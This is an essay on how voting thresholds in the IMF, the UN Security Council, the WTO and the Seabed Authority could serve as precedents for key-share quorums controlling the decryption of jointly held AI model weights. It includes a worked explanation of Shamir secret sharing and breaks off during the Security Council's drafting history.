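# Voting Rules in International Organizations as Precedents for Key-Share Quorums over AI Model Weights

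## How a voting rule works as a key-share quorum

International organizations make decisions by vote, or by bargaining with the likely vote in mind. Some of these decisions concern property the members hold in common, such as money, gold, uranium and satellites. The voting rule sets how many members, or how large a share of the votes, it takes to use the property. Cryptographers can set a similar rule for a digital file by splitting its decryption key into pieces, giving the pieces to different holders, and choosing in advance how many holders must combine their pieces to open the file. Some proposals for governing advanced AI would apply this to the file that contains an AI model, with governments as the holders. States have little or no experience of sharing a model this way, but they have voted over other shared assets for some eighty years. Those votes are probably the closest evidence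 on which thresholds governments will accept and what happens once they do.

The file contains the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its job well. A large model has billions of them. Training is expensive, but copying the weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable computers can run the model and retrain it to remove its developer's safeguards. States might hold weights jointly because they paid for the training together, or because none of them would trust a partner with sole control of something so useful in war and commerce. A 2026 proposal modelled on the satellite organization Intelsat would require two-thirds of the founding states to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

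### Splitting the key

Suppose three states want any two of them to be able to open the file. The usual solution, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, needs only school algebra. Two simpler methods don't work. If each state had a full copy of the key, one state could act alone. If the key were cut into three strips, opening the file would take all three, so losing one would lock the file permanently, and each strip would reveal part of the key.

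Suppose the key is the number 5. A trusted dealer (a person or a machine) picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, say f(x) = 5 + 3x, and calculates its value at three points. State A receives 8, the value at x = 1. State B receives 11, the value at x = 2, and state C receives 14, the value at x = 3. Each value is a key share, a piece of the key that is useless until combined with enough others.

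Any two points determine a line. A and B can see that the line rises by 3 in one step, so it crosses the axis one step back from 8, at 5. A and C see a rise of 6 over two steps, which is also 3 per step, and get the same answer, as do B and C. State A alone knows only that the line passes through 8 at x = 1, and a line through that point could cross the axis at any value.

That is a 2-of-3 key-share quorum. In an m-of-n quorum, any m of the n key shares are enough to recover the key. For a larger m, the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial curve of degree m − 1, which m points determine. Three points determine a parabola, for example, and four determine a cubic. There can be any number of holders, because the dealer can always pick another point on the same curve.

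In the toy version, if A knew that the slope was a positive whole number, it could infer from its share of 8 that the key was less than 8. Real schemes prevent this by using modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round at a prime the way hours wrap round a clock. With 17 as the prime, the shares are still 8, 11 and 14, but every possible key from 0 to 16 fits A's share with exactly one slope. If the dealer drew the slope at random, A's share gives it no information about the key. A working system uses a prime many digits long. It splits only the key, and the weights stay together in one large encrypted file.

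### Who can release and who can block

In an m-of-n quorum, any m members form a releasing coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to use the asset. Any n − m + 1 members form a blocking coalition, a group whose refusal is enough to prevent release, because only m − 1 key shares remain. At 6-of-9, any six members can release the asset and any four can block its release.

| Rule for nine equal members | Smallest releasing coalition | Smallest blocking coalition |
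|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 (simple majority) | 5 | 5 |
| 6-of-9 (two-thirds) | 6 | 4 |
| 7-of-9 (three-quarters, rounded up) | 7 | 3 |
| 9-of-9 (unanimity) | 9 | 1 |

When the threshold is at or below half of the key shares, two groups with no member in common can each open the file. At 4-of-9, for example, two separate groups of four could each obtain the model. A threshold above half prevents this because any two groups large enough to open the file must overlap. At 6-of-9, they share at least three members.

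Many of the organizations that hold money use a weighted vote, in which members have unequal numbers of votes, usually based on contribution, use or population. Suppose four members hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the votes, and release requires 75 percent. The other members have only 60 percent without the largest member and only 70 percent without the second largest, so each of these two has a sole veto, meaning it can block release alone. In general, at a threshold of T percent, a member has a sole veto if it holds more than 100 − T percent of the votes, which is 25 percent in this example.

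The example has another lesson. Every releasing coalition consists of the two big members plus at least one of the small ones, and it makes no difference which. The member with 20 percent has twice the votes of the member with 10 percent and exactly the same power. Vote shares matter where they carry a member across a line, and hardly at all elsewhere, so a government may reasonably fight over one percentage point and give away five. (A plain key-share quorum treats all holders alike; a designer who wanted to copy a weighted vote would have to give some members more key shares than others.)

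Extra conditions can also let a much smaller coalition block a measure than the headline fraction suggests. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining of the deep ocean floor, has a 36-member Council. Its two-thirds threshold is 24 votes, which alone would take thirteen members to block. According to *Lit review of some international organisations* (rosehadshar, 2026), a measure also needs at least a tied vote in each of the Council's four chambers, three of which have only four members. Three states in a small chamber can therefore block a measure that the other 33 support. A double majority, which requires both enough members and enough weight, has the same effect, since opponents need to defeat only one of the two counts.

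### Silence, absence and deadlock

Organizations differ on whether the counting base for a two-thirds majority is all the votes that exist or only the votes cast. With nine members who have one vote each, approving a release takes six yes votes if the base is all nine votes. If the base is the votes cast and three members abstain, four yes votes against two noes are enough. A lock that requires six of nine key shares would stay shut in that second case, because only four members voted to release.

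In a large organization, a motion can pass with the votes of far fewer than half the members. The legal scholar Stephen Zamora, whose 1980 survey rosehadshar quotes, found that most organizations let a body vote once a simple majority of members is present, and then decide most matters by a simple majority of votes cast. The required attendance is called the attendance quorum, and it is unrelated to a key-share quorum. In an organization of 100 members, 51 could attend and 26 of them could carry a motion. A reader who took "majority rule" to mean 51-of-100 would assume almost twice as many votes as the motion needed.

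A key-share quorum is always counted against every share that exists, so a withheld share has the same effect as a no vote, whether the holder is opposed, undecided, going through a change of government or unable to find the device. An abstention in a vote may not count at all, and in some organizations it amounts to consent. Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, cites the World Trade Organization's definition, under which consensus exists if no member present formally objects. A government that dislikes a decision there can let it pass by staying silent or staying away. Payton also describes a General Assembly resolution on a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which drew 146 votes in favour, none against and five abstentions. The resolution passed easily, but if each of those 151 states had held a key share to a lock that needed every share,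 the five abstainers would have kept it closed.

Consensus, which looks like the most lenient voting rule, becomes very strict when someone translates it literally into cryptography. A decision that would have passed because no member minded enough to object now requires every member to act. Payton finds it puzzling that an organization as large and divided as the WTO, which had 153 members at the time, almost never votes if consensus there really means that all of them agree. Part of the explanation is surely that members can easily let a decision pass by staying silent, an option that a key-share quorum removes.

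The remaining variable is the default, meaning what happens to the asset if no decision is reached. Encrypted weights can only stay encrypted, but a voting rule can make release the default. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) notes that a WTO panel's ruling on a trade dispute takes effect automatically unless there is a consensus against it. A single member who wants the ruling can therefore secure it, so the smallest releasing coalition is one. Time limits can also make release the default. If states freeze an asset for six months at a time and renewal requires unanimity, one state can release the asset by refusing to renew, even though its formal power is only to block.

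Four questions are therefore enough to translate any voting rule into the language of key shares, and to show where the translation breaks down:

- Who can release the asset?
- Who can block its release?
- What is the counting base?
- What is the default?

### What a higher threshold costs

*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) explains why states often don't choose unanimity, though all of them would if blocking had no downside. As the voting threshold rises, decisions become harder to reach because more states must agree, but states are outvoted less often because fewer of them can be on the losing side. Posner and Sykes call the burden of reaching agreement decision costs and the harm from being outvoted exploitation costs.

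In the passages rosehadshar quotes from their paper, decision costs come from two sources. First, some decisions help most members a lot and hurt a few a little. Under unanimity, these fail unless the winners compensate the losers, and arranging compensation between states is expensive. Second, a state that would gain from a decision can still hold out for payment, since the others cannot proceed without its consent.

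In a hypothetical example, nine states consider a plan that would give six of them a gain of 2 each and the other three a loss of 1 each, leaving the group better off by 9. At 6-of-9 the plan passes. At 7-of-9 the winners must pay at least one loser to consent, and at 9-of-9 they must satisfy all three, each of which knows it can block the plan and may demand far more than its loss of 1. A second plan would give five states a gain of 1 each and the other four a loss of 3 each, leaving the group worse off by 7. It passes at 5-of-9 but fails at 6-of-9. No threshold can pass every plan that benefits the group and block every plan that harms it, which is roughly why Posner and Sykes judge all the existing systems unsatisfactory. They blame the difficulty of the design problem more than great-power politics. As a remedy, they explore quadratic voting, in which a member can buy extra votes on matters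 it cares about at a steeply rising price, but they concede that it may be too unusual for anyone to adopt soon.

Posner and Sykes use this trade-off to predict that groups of similar states will accept lower thresholds, since members who want the same things have less to fear from one another. They also think the right threshold depends on the decision. The Seabed Authority's Council needs unanimity to distribute the proceeds of mining, a stricter rule than it applies to its other work. They think this makes sense because members are most at risk of exploitation, and delay does the least harm, when a decision merely divides up money. Applied to model weights, the same reasoning favours a high threshold where a release would mainly shift advantage from some members to others, and a lower one where every member loses by waiting. It does not determine which kind of release the members are facing,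 and they may well disagree about that too.

The right to leave an organization also protects states that are outvoted. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans examined organizations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that a legal right of exit is more common where decisions are made by majority or weighted vote than where they require unanimity. They interpret this right as insurance for weaker members, because a majority that wants to keep them has to restrain itself. This is plausible for a bank or a trade body, where the majority needs the minority's continued participation. An exit right would give much less protection to a state outvoted on the release of model weights, because leaving does not take the weights back from those who have already decrypted them.

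### How common each kind of rule is

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, give the broadest count of the voting rules states have chosen. Their data cover 266 organizations founded between 1944 and 2005, which they put at 80 percent of those founded after 1943. They sort the rules into unanimity, majority rule and weighted voting. Members have equal votes under both unanimity and majority rule, but only unanimity lets a single member block a decision. Under weighted voting, some members have more votes than others. Forethought rounds the shares to about 45 percent majority, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted, or roughly 120, 90 and 50 organizations. Nine of the 266 had no voting rule when they were founded.

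International organizations that have held very valuable assets rarely use plain majority rule, though it is the most common type of rule in the data. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), Intelsat and most development banks weight their votes, and five members of the UN Security Council have vetoes. Posner similarly reports in *Voting rules in international organizations* that courts, commissions and the General Assembly use majority rule, while the IMF, the World Bank, the Security Council and the Seabed Authority all use some kind of special majority, meaning any required majority above one half. Forethought, in an informal survey written for a series on governments developing advanced AI together, also found the strictest rules where money, security or changes to the founding treaty were at stake.

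The 45-35-20 split also can't be read as the odds that states will choose a given rule for a shared asset. Blake and Payton recorded one rule per organization: the rule at its founding, in its highest body, for regular business. They left out the rules for extraordinary measures, and the sale of gold or the release of a reserve is often just that. An organization may decide its ordinary business by simple majority and still require a far larger majority before anyone touches the vault. The majority class hides further variation because, as Daßler and colleagues point out, it includes every threshold short of unanimity so long as the votes are equal. A 5-of-9 rule and an 8-of-9 rule land in the same box, though blocking takes five members under one and two under the other. (Blake and Payton say that most of the class is simple majority.)

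Blake and Payton argue that formal rules matter even in the many organizations that seldom vote, because governments know how a vote would come out and bargain accordingly. Their example is the Inter-American Development Bank, which takes most decisions by consensus, but where sponsors have withdrawn loan proposals that lacked the support to win a formal vote. Their argument seems right for a lender whose members can work out the result in advance. It also means that the record of votes cast understates how often a threshold has stopped a proposal, because the proposals it stopped never came to a vote.

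The data are more useful for showing which organizations choose which rule. For an organization with no other special features, Blake and Payton's statistical model puts the chance of unanimity at roughly 50 percent with about five founding members, about 25 percent with fifteen, and close to zero beyond forty. A focus on international security raises the chance of unanimity by 48 percentage points. Being a bank or a fund raises the chance of weighted voting by 76 points, which Blake and Payton attribute to the need to attract the few states that can contribute large sums. Having a major power among the founders raises the chance of weighted voting by another 8 points.

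A group of states holding model weights would probably be small and focused on security, so based on these figures it would likely require unanimity. It would also depend on one or two members for most of the money, chips and expertise, and members in that position have usually insisted on more votes than the rest.

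## The International Monetary Fund's 85 percent majority

The International Monetary Fund is a well-documented case of states sharing a pool of money under a weighted vote. Delegates from 44 countries agreed to create it at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in 1944, and by the IMF's count it now has 191 members. They pay into the pool and can borrow from it when they run short of foreign currency. A simple majority of the votes cast can approve a loan, but a few larger decisions, including any sale of the Fund's gold, need 85 percent of all votes, including those not cast. The United States, with about 16.5 percent, is the only member that can block these decisions alone.

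### What the members hold in common

Each member has a quota, a sum that roughly follows the size of its economy. According to the IMF's *Fund Finances*, a chapter of the Fund's official history, the quota determines how much the member pays in, how much it can borrow, its share of any new reserves the Fund creates, and its votes. These purposes conflict. A larger quota for a likely borrower gives that country more votes and more access to loans, but adds little to what other members can borrow.

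Members normally pay three-quarters of a quota in their own currency. *Legal Technique in the Creation of a New International Reserve Asset* (1969), by Joseph Gold, then the Fund's General Counsel, describes how members borrow from the pool. A member in difficulty uses its own money to buy dollars or another useful currency, and reverses the purchase within three to five years. The Fund can't readily lend the whole pool, because no member in difficulty wants the currency of another country in difficulty. At the end of 1989, quota payments came to about 90 billion in the Fund's unit of account, and holdings it could not readily lend came to 43 billion. States whose currencies are always in demand supply most of what the Fund can use, which gives them more leverage than their quotas alone would give them.

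The second asset is gold. The founders required each member to pay part of its quota, normally a quarter, in gold, and by the mid-1970s the Fund held about 150 million ounces.

The third is a power to create reserves. A special drawing right (SDR) is an entry in the Fund's books that a member counts among its reserves and can exchange for another member's currency. As Joseph Gold explained, its value rests on the members' legal obligation to accept it from one another. No gold or currency backs it. When the Fund creates SDRs, it gives them to all participating members in proportion to their quotas. (The SDR is also the Fund's unit of account, worth about $1.38 at the exchange rate the Fund used for its 2010 reform.) This power resembles model weights more closely than gold does, because using it does not exhaust it.

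Each IMF member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota, plus an equal share of a block of basic votes, which the IMF now fixes at 5.502 percent of total votes. The founders had instead given each member 250 basic votes, to recognize the equality of states, and made no provision for that number to grow. As quotas grew, basic votes fell from about 11 percent of the total, on the founders' own figures, to 4 percent in 1989. A 2008 reform replaced the fixed number with the percentage. Small holders of key shares would be slowly diluted in the same way if the designers gave each of them a fixed number and later issued more to the big contributors.

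### A different majority for each use

The Fund's rules set a series of increasing majority thresholds, most of which appear in a list of special majorities that the IMF (2016) published with its accounts of its financial operations. The last column below counts members individually, using recent vote shares.

| Decision | Votes needed | Fewest members who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loan | More than half of the votes cast | 9, if everyone votes |
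| Charges on loans; interest rate on SDRs; suspending a member's votes | 70 percent of all votes | 4 |
| Sale of gold; change in quotas; creation of SDRs; expelling a member | 85 percent of all votes | 1 |
| Amendment of the founding treaty | 85 percent of all votes, held by at least three-fifths of members | 1 |

The IMF measures its ordinary and special majorities against different totals. About two dozen executive directors, most of whom represent a group of countries, decide on loans by a majority of the votes cast. They can meet once a majority of directors with half the total votes is present, so in principle a loan could pass with just over a quarter of all votes. In practice the directors rarely vote, and the chair judges how a vote would turn out. The 70 and 85 percent majorities are shares of all votes, whether or not they are cast, just as a key-share quorum is a fraction of all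 key shares.

A smaller gradation applies to profits from selling some of the Fund's older gold. Moving them into the general pool requires a 70 percent majority, while using them to help developing members with their balance of payments requires 85 percent. The members made it harder to give the money to some members than to keep it for all, much as the Seabed Authority does with mining proceeds.

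An unofficial copy of the Fund's voting table, *eds voting power*, lists the United States with 831,401 votes, or 16.50 percent. Suppose the Fund's gold were behind a lock with 1,000 key shares, divided among the members in proportion to their votes, and opening it took 850 shares. The United States would hold 165. The other 190 members would hold 835 together, 15 too few to open the lock without the United States. No small group could open it either, because even the largest members would need more than forty of their number to reach 85 percent.

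No other member comes close to a sole veto. Japan has 6.14 percent of the votes and China 6.08. Brookings' *The governance of the International Monetary Fund at age 75*, a 2019 commentary, says China's quota is only about half of what the Fund's formula would give it. Doubling that quota would still leave China short of 15 percent.

Joseph Gold (1976) pointed out in *A Report on Certain Recent Legal Developments in the International Monetary Fund* that only the United States could block an 85 percent decision alone, by opposing it or abstaining, but that any group of members with more than 15 percent of the votes could also block one, whether or not they had organized in advance. Today three other states are enough. Japan, China and Germany, for example, together have about 17.5 percent. The 27 members of the European Union have roughly 25.5 percent, and the five largest of them (Germany,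 France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands) have 16 percent.

The BRICS countries show how a small gain in votes can give a group the power to block decisions that need an 85 percent majority. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together hold about 14.2 percent of the votes, which is too little to block. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia, which joined the group in 2024 and 2025, add about 2.7 percent, bringing the total to nearly 16.9 percent. On paper the enlarged group has the same power to block as the United States, but it would have to hold together ten governments, some of which borrow from the Fund and two of which, India and China, often disagree.

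Countries also find it harder to block a decision together in the smaller Executive Board. Each director must cast the votes of all the countries they represent as a single unit. Belgium, for instance, shares a director with Andorra and Armenia. EU states can add up their votes on quotas or SDRs because those decisions go to the Board of Governors, where every member has a seat. A gold sale goes to the executive directors, several of whom would have to cast the votes of non-EU countries along with those of EU members.

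### Where 85 came from

The Fund reached the 85 percent threshold in two steps. Only one was meant to protect the American veto, though people often explain the whole threshold that way.

The IMF's original treaty, as printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large, required "a four-fifths majority of the total voting power" to change quotas. Amendments required four-fifths of the votes and three-fifths of the members. In the late 1960s the United States had about 22 percent of the votes, more than the 20 percent it needed to be sure of blocking either.

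The six states of the European Common Market together held about 16 percent of the votes. They had become much richer since 1944, and the creation of SDRs would oblige them, like other members in a strong position, to provide their currency in exchange for the new asset. If the required majority had been 80 percent, the United States could have blocked an issue of SDRs but the six could not. Joseph Gold wrote that giving the Common Market an influence "comparable to that of the United States" required a special majority that the original treaty did not contain. As part of a wider compromise, the majority was set at 85 percent, which took effect with the first amendment in 1969. Members with more than 15 percent of the votes could now block an issue, so the six could do so if they voted together.

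The United States already had a secure veto, and this step gave a second group the same power. Gold thought the issue was so sensitive that, if it had persisted, members might have found it easier to put SDRs in a separate organization.

In 1976 the members agreed on a package that raised total quotas by a third, doubled the oil exporters' share and rewrote much of the treaty. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended it in a report that the U.S. Senate Banking Committee's *Amendments of the Bretton Woods Agreements Act* (1976) reprints in full. The American share of votes was to fall from 20.75 to 19.96 percent. With a threshold of 80 percent, the United States could no longer have blocked important decisions alone, because the other members would have had 80.04 percent of the votes. The package also raised the majority for those decisions to 85 percent. The committee told the Senate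 that this would allow the United States to keep its veto "even if there are more relative shifts in the voting power".

A committee urging the Senate to approve a treaty has reason to emphasize what its own country gained, so the report is weak evidence of what the negotiators as a whole intended. The arithmetic is better evidence, because without the change, the package that cut the United States' votes would also have ended its veto over amendments, and the Senate would surely have noticed. It seems most likely that the Europeans secured the 85 percent figure in 1969 for their own protection and that the United States found it a convenient fallback in 1976.

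The American share has continued to fall since then, from almost 20 percent to 16.5, and its margin above 15 percent has shrunk from five percentage points to one and a half. Negotiators have watched that margin closely. An IMF (2010) table on the Fund's largest recent reform shows the American share falling only from 16.73 to 16.48 percent, although the reform shifted far more voting power among the other members.

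### The second lock in Washington

For several of these decisions, the United States cannot give its consent without Congress. This requirement is a form of domestic approval, which is consent that a state's own law requires before its representative may vote yes or before its vote takes effect. In 1976 the Treasury Secretary voted for the new quotas in March and for the amendments in April, but under American law neither vote amounted to acceptance until Congress had authorized it. The law also bars the executive from lending to the Fund on its own authority. In key-share terms, the largest holder needs its legislature's approval to use its share for these decisions.

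The gold sales of the 1970s show how Congress came to add more controls on the Fund's gold. Governments had decided to remove gold from the monetary system, though France had long wanted it to stay central, and the Fund had to dispose of some of its gold without ruining the market. Under the bargain they reached, the Fund returned one-sixth of its gold, about 25 million ounces, to members in proportion to their quotas. They paid the official price of about $42 an ounce when the market price was near $120. This gave members a gain of nearly $2 billion, most of which went to rich countries, and the Foreign Relations Committee described it as a quid pro quo for France. The Fund auctioned another sixth to finance cheap loans to poor countries. Some of the better-off developing countries objected to the profits on their gold going to others, so the members set aside 28 percent of the auction profits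 to distribute directly to developing countries according to quota.

These are the side payments that Posner and Sykes expect when a threshold is high. They were made to assemble a coalition large enough to release the gold, and none had much to do with gold's role in the monetary system. About a year and a half passed between the first Franco-American understanding and the opening of the auctions.

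Members of the House of Representatives then complained that the cheap loans were foreign aid and that the executive had supported them without asking Congress. They added a clause to the 1976 bill that forbids the American representative to approve another such trust fund using the Fund's resources unless Congress agrees. The first big use of the shared gold thus led to a stricter rule for the next one, but that rule is in American law, not in the Fund's treaty.

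The next large sale came three decades later. In 2008 the Fund was short of income because it relied on interest from loans and few countries were borrowing. Its managers proposed to sell about an eighth of the remaining gold and invest the profits. The sale needed an 85 percent majority, so it needed the support of the United States, which required an act of Congress. The passage in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* authorizes a vote to sell up to 12,965,649 ounces, subject to conditions. The sales had to follow guidelines for protecting the gold market. The Treasury had to consult congressional committees on the use of the proceeds at least 30 days before the vote. It also had to seek at least $4 billion in Fund support for low-income countries, to be delivered within six years, and at least two years of interest relief on their cheap loans.

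Congress passed this in June 2009, the executive directors approved the sale that September, and the Fund finished selling by the end of 2010. Other governments and many campaigners had also wanted more help for poor countries, so the conditions were not forced on unwilling partners. Still, a single legislature wrote them. Any member with a sole veto can likewise set the terms on which it will agree, so it rarely has to refuse outright.

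### Five years for one reform, six months for another

In a more striking example, the same 2009 statute let the United States accept an amendment that the Board of Governors had approved in 1997. The amendment provided for a one-time issue of SDRs, mainly for countries that had joined too late to receive the earlier ones. It had gone nearly twelve years without taking effect, and it came into force within two months of the American law.

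The best-known delay was to the 2010 reform. In December of that year the Board of Governors agreed to double total quotas, from about SDR 238.5 billion to SDR 477 billion by the IMF's figures, and to give more votes to large emerging economies. The governors made the quota increase conditional on the entry into force of an amendment on how members choose executive directors, which needed acceptance from 113 members with 85 percent of the votes. By 2014 most members had accepted. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) explained to Congress that acceptance did not have to be unanimous but did have to include the United States, which held 16.75 percent of the votes and had not yet agreed.

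Congress did not approve the reform until December 2015, five years after the governors had, even though it changed little for the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015) explained that the reform would not increase the total American commitment to the Fund, because the money would come out of a separate credit line that the United States already provided. The American share of the votes would fall slightly, but the United States would keep its veto. The reform took effect in January 2016. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017) records that 149 members with 94.04 percent of the votes had accepted the amendment by 21 January 2016. Without the United States, the total would have been about 77 percent, below the required 85 percent.

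An earlier delay nearly halted the Fund's new lending. In 1983 the debt crisis in developing countries had pushed demand for loans to a record, and an agreed quota increase was waiting for approval by Congress, where members were tying it to unrelated domestic disputes. Jacques de Larosière, the Fund's managing director, asked the main central banks for a short-term loan until the increase passed. They refused because a loan would have made it easier for Congress to keep delaying. De Larosière then told the staff to stop discussing new loans unless the Fund could pay for them without borrowed money. President Reagan publicly called the increase essential, and Congress passed it within a few months.

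That pressure was possible because, without a decision, the quotas stayed as they were. As the Fund's money ran out, this hurt everyone, including American banks with large loans to the countries in trouble. In 2010 keeping the old quotas hurt far less, because the Fund could borrow from its members in the meantime, and the reform waited for years. A deadlock over encrypted model weights could follow either pattern. If the members can manage without the model, or use something nearly as good, a blocking member will feel little urgency.

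Domestic law can also speed up a decision. In 2020 the US Treasury opposed a new issue of SDRs, and no proposal came to a vote. The following year a new administration supported one, and in August 2021 the Board of Governors approved the largest in the Fund's history, SDR 456.5 billion (about $650 billion), which members received the same month. The threshold was still 85 percent. Congress had no vote because a 1968 law lets the Treasury agree to new SDRs on its own, as long as the amount allocated to the United States in each period, normally five years, does not exceed the US quota. The United States received about SDR 79.5 billion against a quota of SDR 83 billion, so the issue was apparently sized to stay within that limit.

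This comparison probably matters more for key shares than anything in the Fund's treaty. A founding agreement can set m and n, but whether the holder of an indispensable share can respond in six months or five years depends on a statute that the other holders don't write and may not have read.

The fifteenth quota review ended in 2020 without any increase. Under the sixteenth, the governors approved a 50 percent increase for every member in December 2023, bringing total quotas to about SDR 716 billion. Because every quota was to grow by the same proportion, voting shares would hardly change, which removed the usual fight over them. The increase still needed consent from members with 85 percent of quotas, and therefore from the US Congress. The first deadline, in November 2024, passed without enough consent, and the directors extended it. In the autumn of 2025, the increase was still not in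 force.

### How often can 85 percent be reached?

In *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* (2002), the economist Dennis Leech measured each member's power under the Fund's voting rules, leaving aside the politics of any particular decision. Leech considered every way the members could divide into yes and no, treated each division as equally likely, and counted how often a given member's vote would change the result. For ordinary decisions, the United States had more power by this measure than its share of the votes, and the other members had correspondingly less. The 85 percent rule guaranteed the United States a veto but weakened its ability to get decisions passed, because it needed so many other members to agree. The rule also made the Fund as a whole much less able to act.

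The sociologist James Coleman proposed measuring that last effect by the fraction of all possible divisions in which the motion passes. For example, four members with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the votes can divide between yes and no in 16 ways. If release requires more than half of the votes, it passes in 7 of them. At 75 percent it passes in 3, and at 85 percent in 2, when either all four members agree or all but the smallest do.

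With 191 members, the chance of passing a motion falls far more steeply as the required majority rises. If each member decided its vote by tossing a coin, an ordinary motion would pass about half the time. On recent vote shares, about one motion in 40 would get 70 percent of the votes, and fewer than one in 10,000 would get 85 percent. Reaching 85 percent would require yes votes from the United States and from members holding more than four-fifths of the remaining votes.

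Coleman also separated the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. At 85 percent, the United States can block any decision but has very little power to initiate one, since its yes vote would complete a majority in almost none of the random divisions. A government that asks for a high threshold to protect itself gives up much of its ability to use the asset when it wants to.

The coin-toss figures are not forecasts, because governments share interests, negotiate for months and redraft a proposal until it can pass. Leech's method measures the effect of the voting rule alone, before members' preferences are considered. The Fund's record is much better than those figures. Seven of its first nine quota reviews, up to 1992, produced a general increase, of between 31 and 61 percent. In the next seven reviews, the governors approved three increases. Some of the other four produced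 none more because there was little need than because votes were lacking, so the threshold can't explain the whole drop. The record does show that a group can repeatedly meet an 85 percent requirement if its members want roughly the same thing and can wait.

### The argument over lowering it

In 2009 a committee under Trevor Manuel, then South Africa's finance minister, recommended cutting the threshold for critical decisions from 85 percent to perhaps 70 or 75. Under the 85 percent rule, one member's domestic politics can hold up a decision that nearly all the others have accepted, as happened after 2010, and only one country has this power in an organization that is supposed to serve all its members. A lower threshold would still protect the large contributors because votes would still follow quotas, but each would need the support of other members to block a decision.

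The Bretton Woods Project's *Bridging the democratic deficit* (2007) preferred a double majority of states and of weighted votes. The Project, a British group that monitors the Fund and the World Bank, argued that renegotiating quotas was zero-sum, and that only a double majority could satisfy both poor states that wanted more influence and rich ones that feared losing too much. This change might well make decisions more legitimate, but it would not make them easier to reach, since an extra condition can only add blocking coalitions. The Fund already requires a double majority for amendments, so 77 of its 189 members could block one, however little voting weight they had. To make the Fund quicker to act, the members would also have to lower the weighted threshold.

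Defenders of the 85 percent majority reply that the large contributors would not accept a lower threshold. The Brookings commentary, which otherwise disapproves of vetoes, defends the rule because the strongest members, above all the United States, would otherwise keep the Fund from working. Gianaris (1990), in *Weighted Voting in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank*, argues more broadly that weighted voting is essential to both institutions, and notes that the United States supplied about a third of their money at the start. A member can leave the Fund at any time and settle its account. Since the useful part of the Fund's pool consists of a few strong currencies, the other members would be seriously harmed if one large contributor left or refused to pay more.

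The threat is credible but untested, because no large contributor has ever left. The record also weakens the other half of the reply, that a veto keeps the contributor paying. The United States had its veto in 1983 and 2010, but Congress still delayed the money. Since 1978 the Fund has paid interest on the reserves that members hand over for a quota increase, so taking part has no systematic cost, and real costs do not explain the delay. Opponents in Congress nevertheless kept citing costs that the Fund's historian calls imagined.

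A voting threshold that is too rarely met encourages members to put their resources where it does not apply. Other member governments that could not enlarge the quotas lent to the Fund instead, through a standing credit arrangement and a set of bilateral loans. By 2019 quotas provided only 49 percent of the Fund's resources, according to the Brookings figures. Most of the rest came from these loans, which expire unless the lenders renew them.

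It also matters who would gain from a lower threshold. The figures below use the same vote shares as before.

| Group | Share of votes | At 85 percent | At 80 percent | At 75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5 | Can block | Cannot | Cannot |
| BRICS (ten members) | 16.9 | Can block | Cannot | Cannot |
| European Union (27 members) | 25.5 | Can block | Can block | Can block, just |

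A return to the founders' 80 percent would end the American sole veto, though the United States could still block decisions with the support of any one of Japan, China, Germany, France or Britain. It would also take away the blocking power that the BRICS countries have only just acquired, while leaving the Europeans with theirs. Some of the governments that complain most about the American veto would therefore lose their own, and they may come to like the 85 percent rule, as the Common Market did, because it gives them a veto. Founders of later funds have also chosen majorities of 75 or 85 percent. The IMF's rule is very hard to change because it is written into the treaty, which can be amended only with an 85 percent majority.

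## The Security Council veto and the assets it has controlled

The United States is the only country with a veto in the IMF, which it has because of the size of its vote. In the UN Security Council, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each have a veto because the UN Charter names them as permanent members, regardless of how much they contribute. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms. The Council does not hold assets itself, but every UN member must carry out its sanctions, so its votes have decided who could use Iraq's oil revenue, Libya's sovereign wealth fund and Iran's assets abroad.

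### Five named members and any four others

Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Voting System*, gives each Security Council member one vote. Procedural decisions need any nine of the fifteen votes. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". As a key-share quorum, this requires all five permanent members plus any four of the other ten. One permanent member can block such a decision alone, and any seven members can block it together because only eight are left.

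A single lock could reproduce this rule if its designer gave each permanent member seven key shares and each elected member one, and required 39 of the 45. The permanent members would together hold 35 and need four more. If one of them refused, the other fourteen members would hold only 38. That threshold is about 87 percent, close to the IMF's 85. But if every member voted by coin toss, a resolution would pass about one time in 39, far more often than an 85 percent decision in the Fund, mainly because the Council has far fewer members. A permanent member's vote would change the result about ten times as often as an elected member's.

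### Yalta and San Francisco

The Allies drafted much of the Charter at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in 1944 but left the voting rule open. The Soviet Union wanted the great powers to be able to veto any decision, even about their own disputes. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled on an American compromise. The Council would have eleven members, and any seven could decide procedural matters. Everything else would need seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, except that a party to a dispute could not vote on proposals to settle it peacefully. This exception did not cover sanctions or force, so a permanent member could always veto their use against itself.

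Fifty states attended the San Francisco conference that finished the Charter. Many of the smaller ones accepted a great-power veto over the use of force but objected to a veto over milder steps, such as investigating a dispute or recommending a settlement. They also disliked that the veto put five states beyond the reach of the system they were all creating, and that those five could keep it forever, since amending the Charter would need their consent. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, led the opposition, and a subcommittee sent the sponsoring governments a list of questions about how far the veto went.

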